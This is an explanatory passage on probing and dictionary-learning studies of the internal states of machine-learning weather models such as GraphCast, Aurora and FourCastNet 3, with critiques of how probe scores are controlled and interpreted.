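# Probing and dictionary learning on the internal states of global machine-learning weather models

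## How global weather models are built and what their latent state is

Global machine-learning weather models are neural networks that take the present state of the atmosphere over the whole Earth and compute its state some hours later. Their developers adjust millions or billions of internal weights until the output matches decades of recorded weather, rather than programming in the laws of motion. Their forecasts now rival or beat those of the physics-based systems that weather services run on supercomputers. Between input and output, a model represents the weather as large arrays of numbers, most of which have no label such as temperature or wind. Probing and dictionary learning are two families of methods for finding out what these numbers represent. A linear probe is a simple model that researchers train to predict one known quantity, such as humidity, from the arrays. In dictionary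 learning, a small add-on network called a sparse autoencoder breaks the arrays into recurring patterns without a quantity chosen in advance, and a person then has to find out what each pattern responds to.

Interest in the internals of these models is partly about trust and partly scientific. Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, describe three possibilities. The models may only interpolate among situations in their training data, they may implicitly solve the known physical equations, or they may encode a new representation of atmospheric physics. Researchers look inside the models because forecast scores cannot easily distinguish these possibilities, since a good interpolator and an equation solver would produce much the same forecast on an ordinary day.

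### Training data and the forecasting task

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Stations, balloons and satellites sample the atmosphere unevenly, so ECMWF uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps. ECMWF's *ERA5 hourly data on pressure levels from 1940 to present* describes how a forecasting center combines its previous forecast with new observations every 12 hours to get a best estimate of the state of the atmosphere, which is the starting point for the next forecast. Rerunning this procedure over past decades produces a reanalysis. According to ECMWF, ERA5 has hourly values from January 1940 onward, on a 31 km grid with 137 vertical levels up to 80 km. Because ERA5 is partly the output of a physics-based model, a network that reproduces it learns that model's biases along with the behavior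 of the real atmosphere.

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind forecasting model of the same name. The model uses ERA5 data at six-hour intervals on a grid of 0.25 degrees, about 28 km at the equator. Each grid point has five surface variables (temperature at 2 meters, two wind components at 10 meters, sea-level pressure and precipitation). It also has six atmospheric variables (temperature, humidity, geopotential and three wind components) on each of 37 pressure levels, which are surfaces of equal pressure used in place of height. The state of the weather at one moment therefore consists of 227 values at each of 1,038,240 points, or 235,680,480 numbers.

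The task is to predict the next such state from the last two:

$$\hat{X}^{t+1} = \mathrm{GraphCast}(X^t, X^{t-1})$$

One step covers six hours. For a longer forecast, called a rollout, the model's output becomes its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Microsoft's Aurora also uses six-hour steps, while ArchesWeather, a smaller model in some of the comparisons, uses 24-hour steps. In early experiments, Lam and colleagues found that two input states gave better forecasts than one, and that a third did not improve them enough to justify the extra memory.

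Training minimizes the squared difference between the forecast and ERA5, weighted by grid-cell area, variable and pressure level. This loss measures only forecast error and has no term for whether the model's internal arrays are readable or resemble quantities a meteorologist would name.

### Encoder, processor, decoder and the residual stream

Global machine-learning weather models differ considerably in design, but they share a three-part framework, as Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*. An encoder maps the weather fields to an internal array. A processor updates that array in a series of blocks, where some operations exchange information between locations and others work on each location separately. A decoder maps the result back to weather fields. The model's latent state is the array it holds between reading its input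 and writing its forecast.

In GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather alike, each processor block adds something to the latent state and does not replace it. Beylich and colleagues write this as

$$\tilde{X}_{i+1} = \tilde{X}_i + F_i(\tilde{X}_i)$$

Here $\tilde{X}_i$ is the latent state after $i$ blocks, and $F_i$ is the function the next block has learned. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream, a term from work on language models. GraphCast has 16 blocks, ArchesWeather 32 and Aurora 48, so one forecast step produces 17, 33 or 49 latent states, including the encoder's output.

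Information that the encoder puts into the stream stays there unless a later block cancels it, so a researcher may find it in late blocks whether or not any block has used it. All 16 of GraphCast's blocks work on the same six-hour step, so depth does not correspond to time, and there is no reason to expect the state after block eight to represent the weather three hours ahead.

### GraphCast's mesh

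GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and its weights are public. Its internal processing takes place on a spherical mesh. The mesh starts as an icosahedron, a solid with 12 corners and 20 triangular faces. Each refinement step splits every face into four and pushes the new corners out onto the sphere. After six steps, the mesh has 40,962 nodes. It also keeps the connections from every coarser mesh, for a total of 327,660 one-way edges, so some edges span a continent and others only a short distance.

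The encoder fills this mesh by passing the inputs at each grid point through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with one hidden layer, and sending the results to nearby mesh nodes. Each node ends up with a vector of 512 numbers. The grid has about 25 points for every mesh node, so this vector has to summarize a whole column of air over a patch of the globe.

The processor then updates every node 16 times. In the compact form that MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, give, the update is

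$$v_i^{l+1} = v_i^l + \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{node}}^{l+1}\Big(v_i^l,\ \sum_{s \to i} \mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{edge}}^{l+1}\big(e_{s \to i}^l,\ v_s^l,\ v_i^l\big)\Big)$$

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- $v_i^l$ is the 512-number vector at node $i$ after layer $l$, and $v_s^l$ is the vector at a neighboring node $s$ that sends to it.
- $e_{s \to i}^l$ is a further vector of 512 numbers, which belongs to the edge from $s$ to $i$.
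- $\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{edge}}$ combines the edge vector with the vectors at both ends into a message.
- The sum adds up the messages from all edges that arrive at node $i$.
- $\mathrm{MLP}_{\mathrm{node}}$ takes the node's present vector and the summed messages and computes an increment.
- The leading $v_i^l$ is the residual stream: the increment goes on top of what was already there.

The superscript $l+1$ on the two MLPs means that each layer has its own weights. Within a layer, all nodes share the same weights, so nodes over Brazil and Siberia differ only in their vectors and connections. This is a fair reason to pool vectors from all over the globe when training a probe or a dictionary. The reason is imperfect because, as MacMillan and Ouellette note, nodes left over from the coarse meshes have more and longer connections than the rest.

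After the last layer, each grid point receives information from the three mesh nodes around it, and a final MLP outputs 227 numbers for that point. These are the predicted changes over six hours, which the model adds to the most recent input state.

At each layer, the latent state of the full-size GraphCast has 40,962 nodes × 512 values per node = 20,972,544 values, about one-eleventh as many as a single weather state. Even the small version, with 10,242 nodes, has 83,902,464 values across its 16 layers, according to Tempest and colleagues.

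These totals exclude the edges. Each edge vector also receives an increment at every layer, so the edges form a second residual stream. They hold 327,660 × 512 numbers, eight times as many as the nodes. MacMillan and Ouellette used only the nodes, partly because of the storage the edges would need, and acknowledge that a fuller account would include them. Beylich and colleagues also leave out the edges, because the decoder never uses the mesh edges. That reasoning is sound for a method that skips the remaining layers and goes straight to the decoder. But the remaining layers do use the edges, so the node vectors alone don't fully describe the model's state halfway through.

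### Aurora's patches and levels

Aurora is a much larger model, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. Its blocks pass information between locations by attention, a learned weighting of how much each location takes from the others. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (*Aurora*, 2024) first trained it on a mixture of six datasets, including ERA5, and then fine-tuned it for particular tasks.

Its encoder treats each weather variable as an image and cuts the image into patches of 4 × 4 grid points, which gives 180 × 360 patches on the 0.25-degree grid. A linear layer turns each patch into a 512-number vector at each vertical level. An attention step then condenses the pressure levels (13 in the usual ERA5 setup) to three latent levels, while the surface keeps a separate level. The model learns how to weight the pressure levels, so none of the three latent levels corresponds to a definite altitude.

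The encoder output thus has 180 × 360 × 4 = 259,200 vectors of 512 numbers, or 132,710,400 values. Each patch covers 16 grid points at two times, with four surface variables and five air variables on 13 levels, so it contains 2,208 weather values. The encoder represents these with 4 × 512 = 2,048 numbers. For the surface level alone, it maps 224 inputs, including static fields, to 512 numbers. Aurora's encoder therefore has room to copy most of its input nearly unchanged, unlike GraphCast's. Experiments would be needed to show whether it does so, but it would not be very surprising if a probe recovered an input variable from Aurora's encoder output.

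The processor has 48 transformer blocks in six stages of 6, 10, 8, 8, 10 and 6 blocks. Between stages, the horizontal resolution halves twice and then doubles twice, while the number of channels rises from 512 to 1,024 to 2,048 and then falls back in the same steps. In the middle stages, the latent state has 45 × 90 patches on four levels, with 2,048 channels per patch, or 33,177,600 numbers in total. Attention operates within local windows, which shift from one block to the next.

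Because the resolution changes between stages, a vector from the third stage has no counterpart of the same shape in the first. Aurora also has shortcuts between stages. Beylich and colleagues report that, in the released code, the first stage's output is fed back in at the start of the last stage and also appended to the final latent state as extra channels, so the decoder receives 1,024 channels per location. Some of the decoder's input has therefore skipped 42 of the 48 blocks.

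### The FourCastNet family

NVIDIA's FourCastNet models were developed from the Fourier neural operator, which does part of its computation on waves of different lengths instead of individual grid points, and from a later version of it for the sphere. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest model, which has 710.9 million parameters. Its ten processor blocks are convolutions, which apply the same learned filter everywhere on the globe. Eight use local filters, and two use global filters defined on the wave components. The model also takes random noise as input, so repeated runs from the same starting weather produce an ensemble of different forecasts.

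Its latent state has 641 channels on a 360 × 720 grid, or about 166 million numbers. The model is unusual in that its encoder handles each physical variable separately and its decoder rebuilds each variable from its own group of channels. We therefore know which variable each channel represents at the processor's input and output. Between them, each block contains an MLP that mixes the channels, so a channel may no longer correspond to its original variable.

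### What the models receive besides the weather

All of these models also take fixed maps, the position on the globe, the date and the hour as inputs, which they do not forecast. These inputs matter when interpreting what is later found inside a network. For example, finding information about coastlines there is little evidence that the network learned it if a coastline map was among its inputs.

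| | GraphCast | Aurora | FourCastNet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather states | two, six hours apart | two, six hours apart | one |
| Land and sea | land–sea mask | land–sea mask, soil type | land mask, sea mask |
| Terrain | geopotential at the surface | geopotential at the surface | orography |
| Position | cosine of latitude; sine and cosine of longitude | latitude and longitude of each patch; patch area | none listed |
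| Date and hour | sine and cosine of local time of day and of progress through the year | hours since January 1, 1970, coded as waves with periods from an hour to a year | only through the angle of the sun |
| Sun | solar radiation arriving at the top of the atmosphere | none listed | cosine of the solar zenith angle |
| Other | none | none | eight fields of random noise |

GraphCast receives solar and calendar values for the two input times and the time being forecast. Together with the 454 weather values from the two input states and the five constants, these values make 474 numbers per grid point. According to Beylich and colleagues, ArchesWeather resembles Aurora in receiving soil type but no explicit solar radiation.

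*Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2025), the first probing study of Aurora, tested whether the boundary between land and sea can be read from the encoder's output. Because the land–sea mask is one of the encoder's inputs, a successful probe shows that the encoder retains this information, but not that Aurora inferred it from the weather. GraphCast also receives solar radiation as an input, so a daily cycle in its latent state may come more or less directly from that input. Aurora doesn't receive solar radiation and has to construct a daily cycle from the time, longitude and temperatures.

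None of the three models takes sea ice as an input, so finding a sign of it inside one of them would be more interesting than finding a sign of the coast.

### Channels, features and directions

Each of the 512 numbers in a GraphCast vector is called a channel, or in some papers a neuron. Mapping one channel at a time and looking for something familiar is rarely enough to interpret a latent state, and Tempest and colleagues' results with small GraphCast show why. Around low-pressure troughs in the middle latitudes, they looked for the pattern that accounts for most of the variation among latent vectors, and channel 464 contributed most to it on two of the three dates they examined. The same channel was among the top six contributors when they repeated the analysis for humidity over the Sahel. Channel 360 also appeared in both cases, and it is often strongly active over most of Africa. Some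 overlap is expected because moisture and pressure waves are not independent in the real atmosphere, and a handful of dates is limited evidence. But the results agree with findings from other neural networks, where many channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

One reason to expect this is that training gives individual channels no special role. Most operations that read the latent vector first multiply it by a matrix of weights. Rotating all the latent vectors and applying the inverse rotation to those matrices would leave the forecast unchanged but change what every channel represents. Beylich and colleagues describe this as the latent space having no privileged basis. The symmetry is probably not exact for GraphCast, because its MLPs end in a normalization step that normally includes a separate learned scale for each channel. A few channels might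 therefore still line up with something meaningful, but there is no reason to assume that they do.

The other reason is that a 512-dimensional space has only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and the weather may well require more distinctions than that. The space has vastly more directions that are nearly perpendicular, and a network can use these with little interference as long as few of the features they represent occur in the same place at once. Tropical cyclones and polar night, for example, rarely occur together.

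Researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a property of the weather, or of the model's processing, that corresponds to a direction in latent space, usually a combination of many channels. The assumption that meaningful concepts take this form is the linear representation hypothesis. MacMillan and Ouellette build on it when they approximate each node's vector as

$$v_i \approx \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, w_j + b$$

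where $w_j$ is the direction for feature $j$, $\alpha_{ij}$ is its activation (how strongly it is present at node $i$), and $b$ is a constant offset. Only a few of the activations at any one node may differ from zero.

If the hypothesis holds for tropical cyclones, for example, a linear probe should be able to detect them, and pushing a latent vector along the cyclone direction should make the forecast more cyclone-like. The hypothesis would fail for a concept that can be recovered only from a nonlinear combination of channels, and a linear probe would miss that information. Some quantities also need more than one direction. Time of day is cyclical, so it needs at least two dimensions, and GraphCast already receives it as a sine and a cosine.

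### A correlation with a feature and the model's use of it

If the activation along a direction closely tracks a physical quantity, the latent state contains information about that quantity, but the forecast may not depend on it. This is a particular concern with a residual stream, because blocks pass along whatever they do not cancel. If the later layers and the decoder are insensitive to the direction, its activation can track the quantity perfectly without affecting the forecast.

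A close match also doesn't establish what the direction represents. MacMillan and Ouellette found two features in GraphCast that follow the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year. They suggest that the model infers the ice from other variables, but state that they have shown only a correlation. The features could instead reflect the seasons, since sea ice is strongly seasonal and GraphCast receives the position of each point and the time of year as inputs. Those inputs, perhaps combined with surface temperature, could produce a pattern that grows and shrinks with the ice without the model computing anything about ice. Distinguishing the two explanations would require looking at years when the ice departed from its usual seasonal course.

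MacMillan and Ouellette raise a similar worry about storms. A feature that activates around hurricanes might only be responding to air rotating faster than some threshold, in which case the model would have no separate representation of a hurricane. To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers must intervene during a run by removing the feature (ablation) or by strengthening or weakening it (steering), then check whether the forecast changes as their interpretation predicts.

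## Linear probes and small decoders trained on Aurora's latent state

Researchers have trained linear probes and slightly larger decoders on Aurora's latent state. Unlike ablation and steering, these methods do not change the forecast, so they take less compute. The meaning of the scores depends a good deal on which quantity the researchers chose to predict and what they compared the scores with.

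### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher first freezes the model, so that its weights stay fixed, and runs it on many inputs to collect latent vectors. Every vector needs a label from another source, for example 1 if its patch of the globe is land and 0 if it is sea. For a yes-or-no label, the usual probe is logistic regression:

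$$p = \sigma(w \cdot v + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $v$ is the latent vector and $p$ is the estimated probability that the label is 1. Training adjusts only the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, a total of 513 numbers for a vector with 512 channels. The weights also define the direction in latent space along which the probability rises fastest. For a continuous quantity such as temperature, the probe is an ordinary linear regression.

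A probe can fit chance patterns in its training data, so its score should come from held-out data. But weather is similar in neighboring patches and in the same patch six hours later, so a random split puts near-copies of many training examples into the test set. Holding out whole regions or whole years avoids most of this problem.

The score also needs a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method in language research, lists several baselines for judging whether a score such as 87.8 is high or low, including always guessing the most common label, a probe on simpler data, and a probe on the same network with random weights.

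Which layer to probe depends on the question. Alain and Bengio found that classes became easier to separate from one layer to the next, and explained this as an indirect result of training, which forces the classes to be separable at the last layer. Aurora has a similar constraint at the end of its processor. *Finetuning a Weather Foundation Model with Lightweight Decoders for Unseen Physical Processes* (Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single linear layer turns the processor's output into each surface variable. A linear probe for the temperature six hours ahead is therefore bound to succeed there if the forecast is accurate. Success is not guaranteed at the encoder's output, but the processor has not yet done any forecasting at that point, so a probe there mainly shows how Aurora represents its input.

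### Rare events and base rates

Accuracy is a poor measure when the label is rare. When MacMillan and Ouellette labeled tropical cyclones on GraphCast's mesh, they had about 10,000 nodes without a cyclone for every node with one. Suppose that a probe has 99% recall, meaning that it finds 99 of every 100 cyclone nodes, and a false-alarm rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one in every 100 of the other nodes. For 100 cyclone nodes and a million others, the counts are:

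| | Cyclone | No cyclone |
|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the node | 99 | 10,000 |
| Probe does not flag it | 1 | 990,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged nodes that really have a cyclone:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

This probe is 99% accurate, but about 99 of every 100 of its alarms are false. A probe that never flagged anything would be 99.99% accurate. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the probe would have to cut its false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%.

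The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is only 0.02 here. Compared with that, the 0.48 that MacMillan and Ouellette got from a single sparse feature is much better than it looks. They weighted the two classes equally during training so the probe could not succeed by ignoring cyclones. This helps the probe learn, but its precision on real maps still depends on how rare cyclones are.

### Land, heat and instability in Aurora's encoder

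Richards and Balan trained logistic regression probes on the output of Aurora's encoder for three concepts: land versus sea, extreme heat over Europe, and atmospheric instability. They used ERA5 fields from July 13 to 16, 2024, which gave ten latent states at six-hour intervals. They describe no held-out data or baseline.

For land and sea, the probe reached 99.89% accuracy, with precision and recall both above 99.7%. *Latent Representations of Land–Sea Boundaries and Extreme Temperature in Aurora's Encoder* (Richards and Balan, 2026) reports an earlier experiment by the same authors that included a held-out test. They trained the probe on three-quarters of the globe, tested it on longitudes 120° to 210°, which include East Asia and Australia, and got 99.87% accuracy. The held-out region has 16,200 patches, so the probe misclassified about 21 of them, mostly along coastlines. Richards explains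 in a blog post with the code that this test used a single moment in August 2022 and counted a patch as land if land covered more than half of it.

The split by longitude is a good choice because the probe could not have memorized Australia, but it doesn't address the larger problem, which is that Aurora receives the land–sea mask as an input. Richards and Balan acknowledge this and point out that the encoder might still have lost the information. That is possible in principle but unlikely. The label is 1 when the average of a patch's 16 mask values exceeds one half, which is a linear rule on the inputs. The encoder's first step is also linear and has room to keep all of a patch's surface inputs. A probe would probably be nearly as accurate on an encoder with random weights.

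The errors at coasts fit this explanation too. A patch that is 49% land and one that is 51% land have opposite labels but almost identical inputs, so any small distortion in the encoder produces mistakes there. These mistakes can occur even if Aurora does not represent coasts as physically intermediate. A more informative experiment would give Aurora a false mask, such as one with an invented island in the Pacific, and check whether the probe's predictions match the mask or the weather.

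For extreme heat, Richards and Balan labeled a patch as hot if its 2-meter temperature exceeded a local threshold. The thresholds were the 75th, 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles from climate projections for Europe. For instability they used the K-index, a rough measure of how favorable the air is for thunderstorms:

$$K = (T_{850} - T_{500}) + T_{d,850} - (T_{700} - T_{d,700})$$

$T$ is temperature and $T_d$ is dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture would start to condense. The subscripts are pressure levels in hectopascals. The index is high when temperature falls quickly with height and the lower air is moist.

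The last column of the table, the share of positive patches, is not in the paper but can be calculated from the paper's accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $(1-A)/(1+R/P-2R)$.

| Concept | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, 75th percentile | 95.71 | 96.28 | 95.12 | about 50 |
| Heat, 90th percentile | 97.19 | 93.50 | 91.52 | about 81 |
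| Heat, 95th percentile | 97.76 | 89.76 | 88.37 | about 90 |
| Heat, 99th percentile | 98.99 | 89.19 | 79.51 | about 97 |
| Instability, K-index threshold 20 | 98.83 | 98.31 | 98.18 | about 67 |
| Instability, K-index threshold 35 | 99.27 | 93.60 | 92.07 | about 95 |

The probe's accuracy rises as the events get rarer, but its recall falls. At the 99th percentile, it misses about one hot patch in five. Richards and Balan conclude that Aurora's encoder is limited in how it represents the rarest extremes.

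The fall in recall could just as well come from the probe. Ordinary logistic regression flags a patch only when it estimates the probability at more than one half, and its estimates are seldom that high when there are few positive examples. Lowering the cutoff would find more hot patches but also raise more false alarms. Richards describes the pattern as expected, since only about 2.8% of the patches in the earlier experiment counted as hot at this threshold. Judging by the scores he gives there, the test set had 2,496 patches, 71 of them hot, and the probe found 55 of those. The patches came from ten moments during heat waves in 2019 and 2022, and he split them at random, so many test patches probably had close neighbors in the training set. These results are weak evidence of a flaw in Aurora, especially since 2-meter temperature is one of its inputs.

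The instability result is a little more informative because the K-index combines temperature and moisture at three heights. The probe therefore shows that differences between heights survive when the encoder merges the pressure levels. But the index is a short formula using Aurora's own inputs, so a probe on the raw fields might do as well.

Richards and Balan also tried to measure how much Aurora relies on each concept. They computed each latent vector's position along the probe's direction, $s = v \cdot w / \lVert w \rVert$, and correlated it with the probe's probability. The correlation was 98% for land and sea but only 45% for the higher instability threshold, so they infer that Aurora relies heavily on the land–sea distinction and that strong instability has limited influence. The correlation can't support this inference because its calculation doesn't involve Aurora's forecast. The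 probability is $\sigma(\lVert w \rVert s + b)$, a fixed function of $s$, so the correlation only measures how close that function is to a straight line over the data.

### Decoding variables that Aurora never received

Lehmann and colleagues tried to decode harder targets, water-related variables that were absent from Aurora's pretraining. They froze the full-size model and trained a separate small decoder for each variable on the processor's output. Each decoder is a three-layer MLP with about 300,000 parameters, so it is more powerful than a linear probe. They trained the decoders on 17,000 samples from 2002 to 2014 and tested them on 1,460 samples from 2020.

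Three of the targets came from ERA5: potential evaporation (how much water would evaporate if the supply were unlimited), runoff, and soil moisture down to one meter. For precipitation, Lehmann and colleagues used MSWEP, a dataset that combines rain gauges, satellites and reanalysis, because ERA5's precipitation has known biases.

They compared the decoders with full fine-tuning, in which they added the new variables to Aurora's inputs and outputs and retrained all its weights. The results for forecasts six hours ahead were:

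| Variable | Correlation, small decoder | Correlation, full fine-tuning | Mean absolute error, small decoder | Mean absolute error, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential evaporation | 0.958 | 0.992 | 0.040 mm | 0.019 mm |
| Soil moisture | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.015 m | 0.001 m |
| Precipitation | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.32 mm | 0.22 mm |
| Runoff | 0.420 | 0.559 | 0.005 mm | 0.003 mm |

Full fine-tuning performed better than the decoders on all four, but it took about twice as long to train and needed 99 GB of GPU memory instead of 65 GB.

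Aurora never received a rainfall map, so the decoder cannot be retrieving a copy of an input, as the land–sea probe probably is. It has to use relationships between rainfall and what Aurora does represent. Lehmann and colleagues explain that this is physically possible because rain tends to fall where winds bring moisture together, and Aurora's variables include both wind and humidity.

The pattern of failures supports this account. Potential evaporation depends mostly on wind, air temperature and pressure, and the decoder predicts it well. Runoff in the basin of Siberia's Ob River comes largely from melting snow. The decoder could not predict this snowmelt runoff, but a fully fine-tuned model could. The decoder also failed to predict terrestrial water storage, which includes groundwater. In a separate experiment with eight energy fluxes, the decoders performed nearly as well as ACE2, a model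 trained on such fluxes, for heat fluxes and thermal radiation. They did worse on solar radiation at the surface, which makes sense because Aurora receives no solar radiation as input and its own variables have no sharp boundary between day and night.

It is less clear whether the latent state contains the relationships between variables or the decoder learns them. The decoder has hidden layers and many training examples, so it may learn to estimate rainfall from a latent state that contains only wind and humidity. In that case, the result would show only that the latent state contains those two variables. Training the same decoder on Aurora's forecast fields would help to settle this. Lehmann and colleagues argue that a network trained on forecast fields may miss physical information in the latent state, but they do not run the comparison.

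High correlations can also come from geography. The Amazon is wet and the Sahara dry year-round, and Aurora receives position, terrain and soil type as inputs. A decoder that had learned only the average soil moisture map would therefore correlate well with the true map. The soil moisture decoder learned more than this, because its output followed the seasons in the Ganges–Brahmaputra basin. Its output varied faster than the real soil moisture, as one would expect from an estimate based on current weather and not on past rain. But without a score for the average map, it is hard to say how much of the 0.969 correlation comes from weather.

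Lehmann and colleagues attribute the larger gap between the decoders and full fine-tuning for soil moisture to land processes that Aurora's latent state lacks. But their fine-tuned model receives the current soil moisture as an input, and soil moisture hardly changes in six hours, so the model could score almost perfectly by copying that input. The gap therefore reflects both the benefit of retraining and the benefit of having soil moisture from six hours earlier as an input.

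The precipitation decoder showed practical skill in longer rollouts. For storm Alex, which brought extreme rain to southern France and northern Italy in October 2020, it located areas of heavy rain several days ahead but underestimated their intensity. The decoder's correlation with MSWEP (0.71) is about the same as those of GraphCast (0.70) and FuXi (0.71), another AI forecaster, though neither of those models was trained on MSWEP. Against ERA5, which both were trained on, GraphCast scores 0.92 and FuXi 0.93, while the decoder scores 0.62.

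### Aurora after fine-tuning for air pollution

Full fine-tuning improves forecasts of new variables, but this improvement doesn't show how the latent state changes. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Aurora that its developers had fine-tuned to forecast air pollution in 12-hour steps, including gases such as ozone, nitric oxide (NO) and nitrogen dioxide (NO₂). The developers fine-tuned it on data from CAMS, the European atmospheric monitoring service, whose own forecasts come from a model with explicit chemistry.

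Hu and colleagues first tested the chemistry of the forecasts. Sunlight breaks NO₂ down into NO, and NO reacts with ozone to form NO₂ again, so the three concentrations should be consistent. They form a smooth pattern in CAMS but a noisy one in Aurora's forecasts. In large areas, Aurora predicted a zero or negative concentration for at least one of the gases, which is physically impossible.

They then added 5 parts per billion (ppb) of both nitrogen gases to the inputs everywhere. This lowered the median surface ozone by 6.1 ppb after 12 hours, and ozone fell in 89% of surface grid cells. That first response is roughly right, since extra NO consumes ozone, although some ozone values went below zero. After 72 hours, the median was 0.5 ppb above the unperturbed forecast. A smaller addition of 0.5 ppb raised ozone in parts of the tropics, which can happen in real air that is rich in organic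 compounds from plants. Aurora does not represent those compounds, so it may have learned which regions respond this way but not the chemistry that causes it.

Adding 100 ppb in a single column over Beijing oddly reduced ozone far away, over India and southern Russia, within 12 hours. In a third test, on a large wildfire in Galicia in July 2022, CAMS carried a plume of carbon monoxide northward for two days, while Aurora had smoothed much of it away after one day.

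Besides these tests of inputs and outputs, Hu and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the model's latent vectors to find the directions along which they vary most. The top three directions accounted for about 45–60% of the variation at each latent level. In the encoder's output, they showed mainly terrain and large-scale circulation, with the Andes and the Tibetan Plateau clearly visible. After the processor, one level had a pattern resembling human activity and another had a sharp boundary between day and night. Both patterns could reflect chemistry, but they could also come from the model's inputs, which include fixed emission maps and the time of day.

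Hu and colleagues conclude that the latent state is still organized mostly around weather, but note that this doesn't mean chemical information is absent. Principal components favor whatever varies most, and a probe can often read a quantity that accounts for very little of the variation. The researchers leave linear probes to future work and suggest using them to look for the rates at which chemical reactions produce and remove a gas. These rates would be a good target because the model neither receives nor predicts them.

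For their main intervention, Hu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder for each of the 48 processor blocks, with 475,136 features in total. The autoencoders reproduced 99.7% of the variance in the first and last stages but only 78–79% in the two middle ones. Some features followed plume-like patterns or the boundary between day and night. One was active almost entirely along a single band of latitude, and the researchers regard it as an artifact.

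They ranked the features by the largest share each accounted for in any single patch's vector. Then they removed each of the top ten in turn, everywhere on the globe, and let the forecast finish. Removing the highest-ranked feature, 2712, changed surface ozone by 0.84 ppb and NO₂ by 0.063 ppb on average. In single grid cells, the changes reached 24 ppb for ozone and 57 ppb for NO₂. Removing feature 2866 had a similar effect on ozone and a smaller one on NO₂.

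So the forecast depends on these features, which a probe could not have shown. It remains unclear what they represent, because removing either one changed all the pollutants together, and the changes followed coastlines and circulation patterns more than any recognizable chemical process. The way the features were selected also favored a large effect, since they make up an unusually large part of some latent vectors. Removing an equally large component along an arbitrary direction would show how much of the effect is specific to these features, but Hu and colleagues report no such comparison.

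### Controls for a good probe score

An untrained copy of the model is probably the most useful control for a probe. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) trained linear probes on the latent vectors of a network that designs molecules, and the probes easily recovered properties such as size and polarity. When they gave the same network random weights and repeated the test, the probes recovered every property essentially as well, and the scores for drug-likeness differed by no more than 0.005. The information came from the description of the atoms in the input and from the way the network combines them, and training had added almost nothing that the probes could detect.

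Another control, the raw-input baseline, trains the same probe on the weather fields themselves. Its results can differ from those of the random-network control, because a random network also transforms its inputs, which can make a nonlinear quantity easier for a linear probe to read. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), a study of small networks that learn arithmetic, recommends running both baselines before treating a probe's success as evidence of learning.

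If a probe can also learn shuffled or random labels, its success with the real ones may be memorization. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gave each word a fixed random label and defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. According to Belinkov, linear probes usually have high selectivity, but more complex probes often do not. A comparable control for weather models could give each location a fixed random label. This would be especially useful for Lehmann and colleagues' decoders, which have enough parameters to memorize a good deal of geography. However, a probe can pass this test even when the information it reads does not come from the model's training. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, random labels gave chance-level scores on every representation, even though some real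 quantities were readable from an untrained network.

One atmospheric study, *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm* (Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana, 2026), has used several of these controls, though on a small regional model. It trained a network on five fields around South Asian monsoon storm systems, without any rainfall data, and then predicted rainfall from the network's frozen latent state. The trained network explained 12.8 percentage points more of the variance than one with random weights. The latent state that the network had rolled forward in time explained 17.4% of the variance in future area-average rainfall, compared with 8.4% for the present-day latent state. These numbers are modest next to Richards and Balan's 99.89%, but they are better evidence of learning because the comparisons remove most of what the inputs and architecture would provide anyway.

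A low score is also hard to interpret. It shows that a linear probe could not read the quantity from that data, but the information may be present in another form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses. The score also depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. In *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026) found no linearly separable cluster of storms in a small version of Aurora, but they had pooled the vectors over the whole United States.

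None of these controls can show that the model uses the information a probe decodes. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' latent vectors.

Even when a model does use a quantity, the probe may find the wrong direction for it. In a linear regression, the weight along each principal direction $k$ of the latent vectors is

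$$w_k = \frac{c_k}{s_k + \lambda}$$

where $c_k$ is the covariance between that direction and the target, $s_k$ is the variance along the direction, and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. With a finite sample, $c_k$ is rarely exactly zero, even for a direction that the model ignores. If $\lambda$ is zero and $s_k$ is tiny, this bit of noise can get a large weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) shows that such probes can predict the target well while changes along their direction fail to affect the network as expected. It recommends choosing the penalty by how well these interventions work, and not by how well the probe predicts. For Aurora, that would mean pushing the latent state along the direction for heat or instability and running the rest of the forecast, which neither Richards and Balan nor Lehmann and colleagues did.

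## Decoding intermediate states back into weather maps

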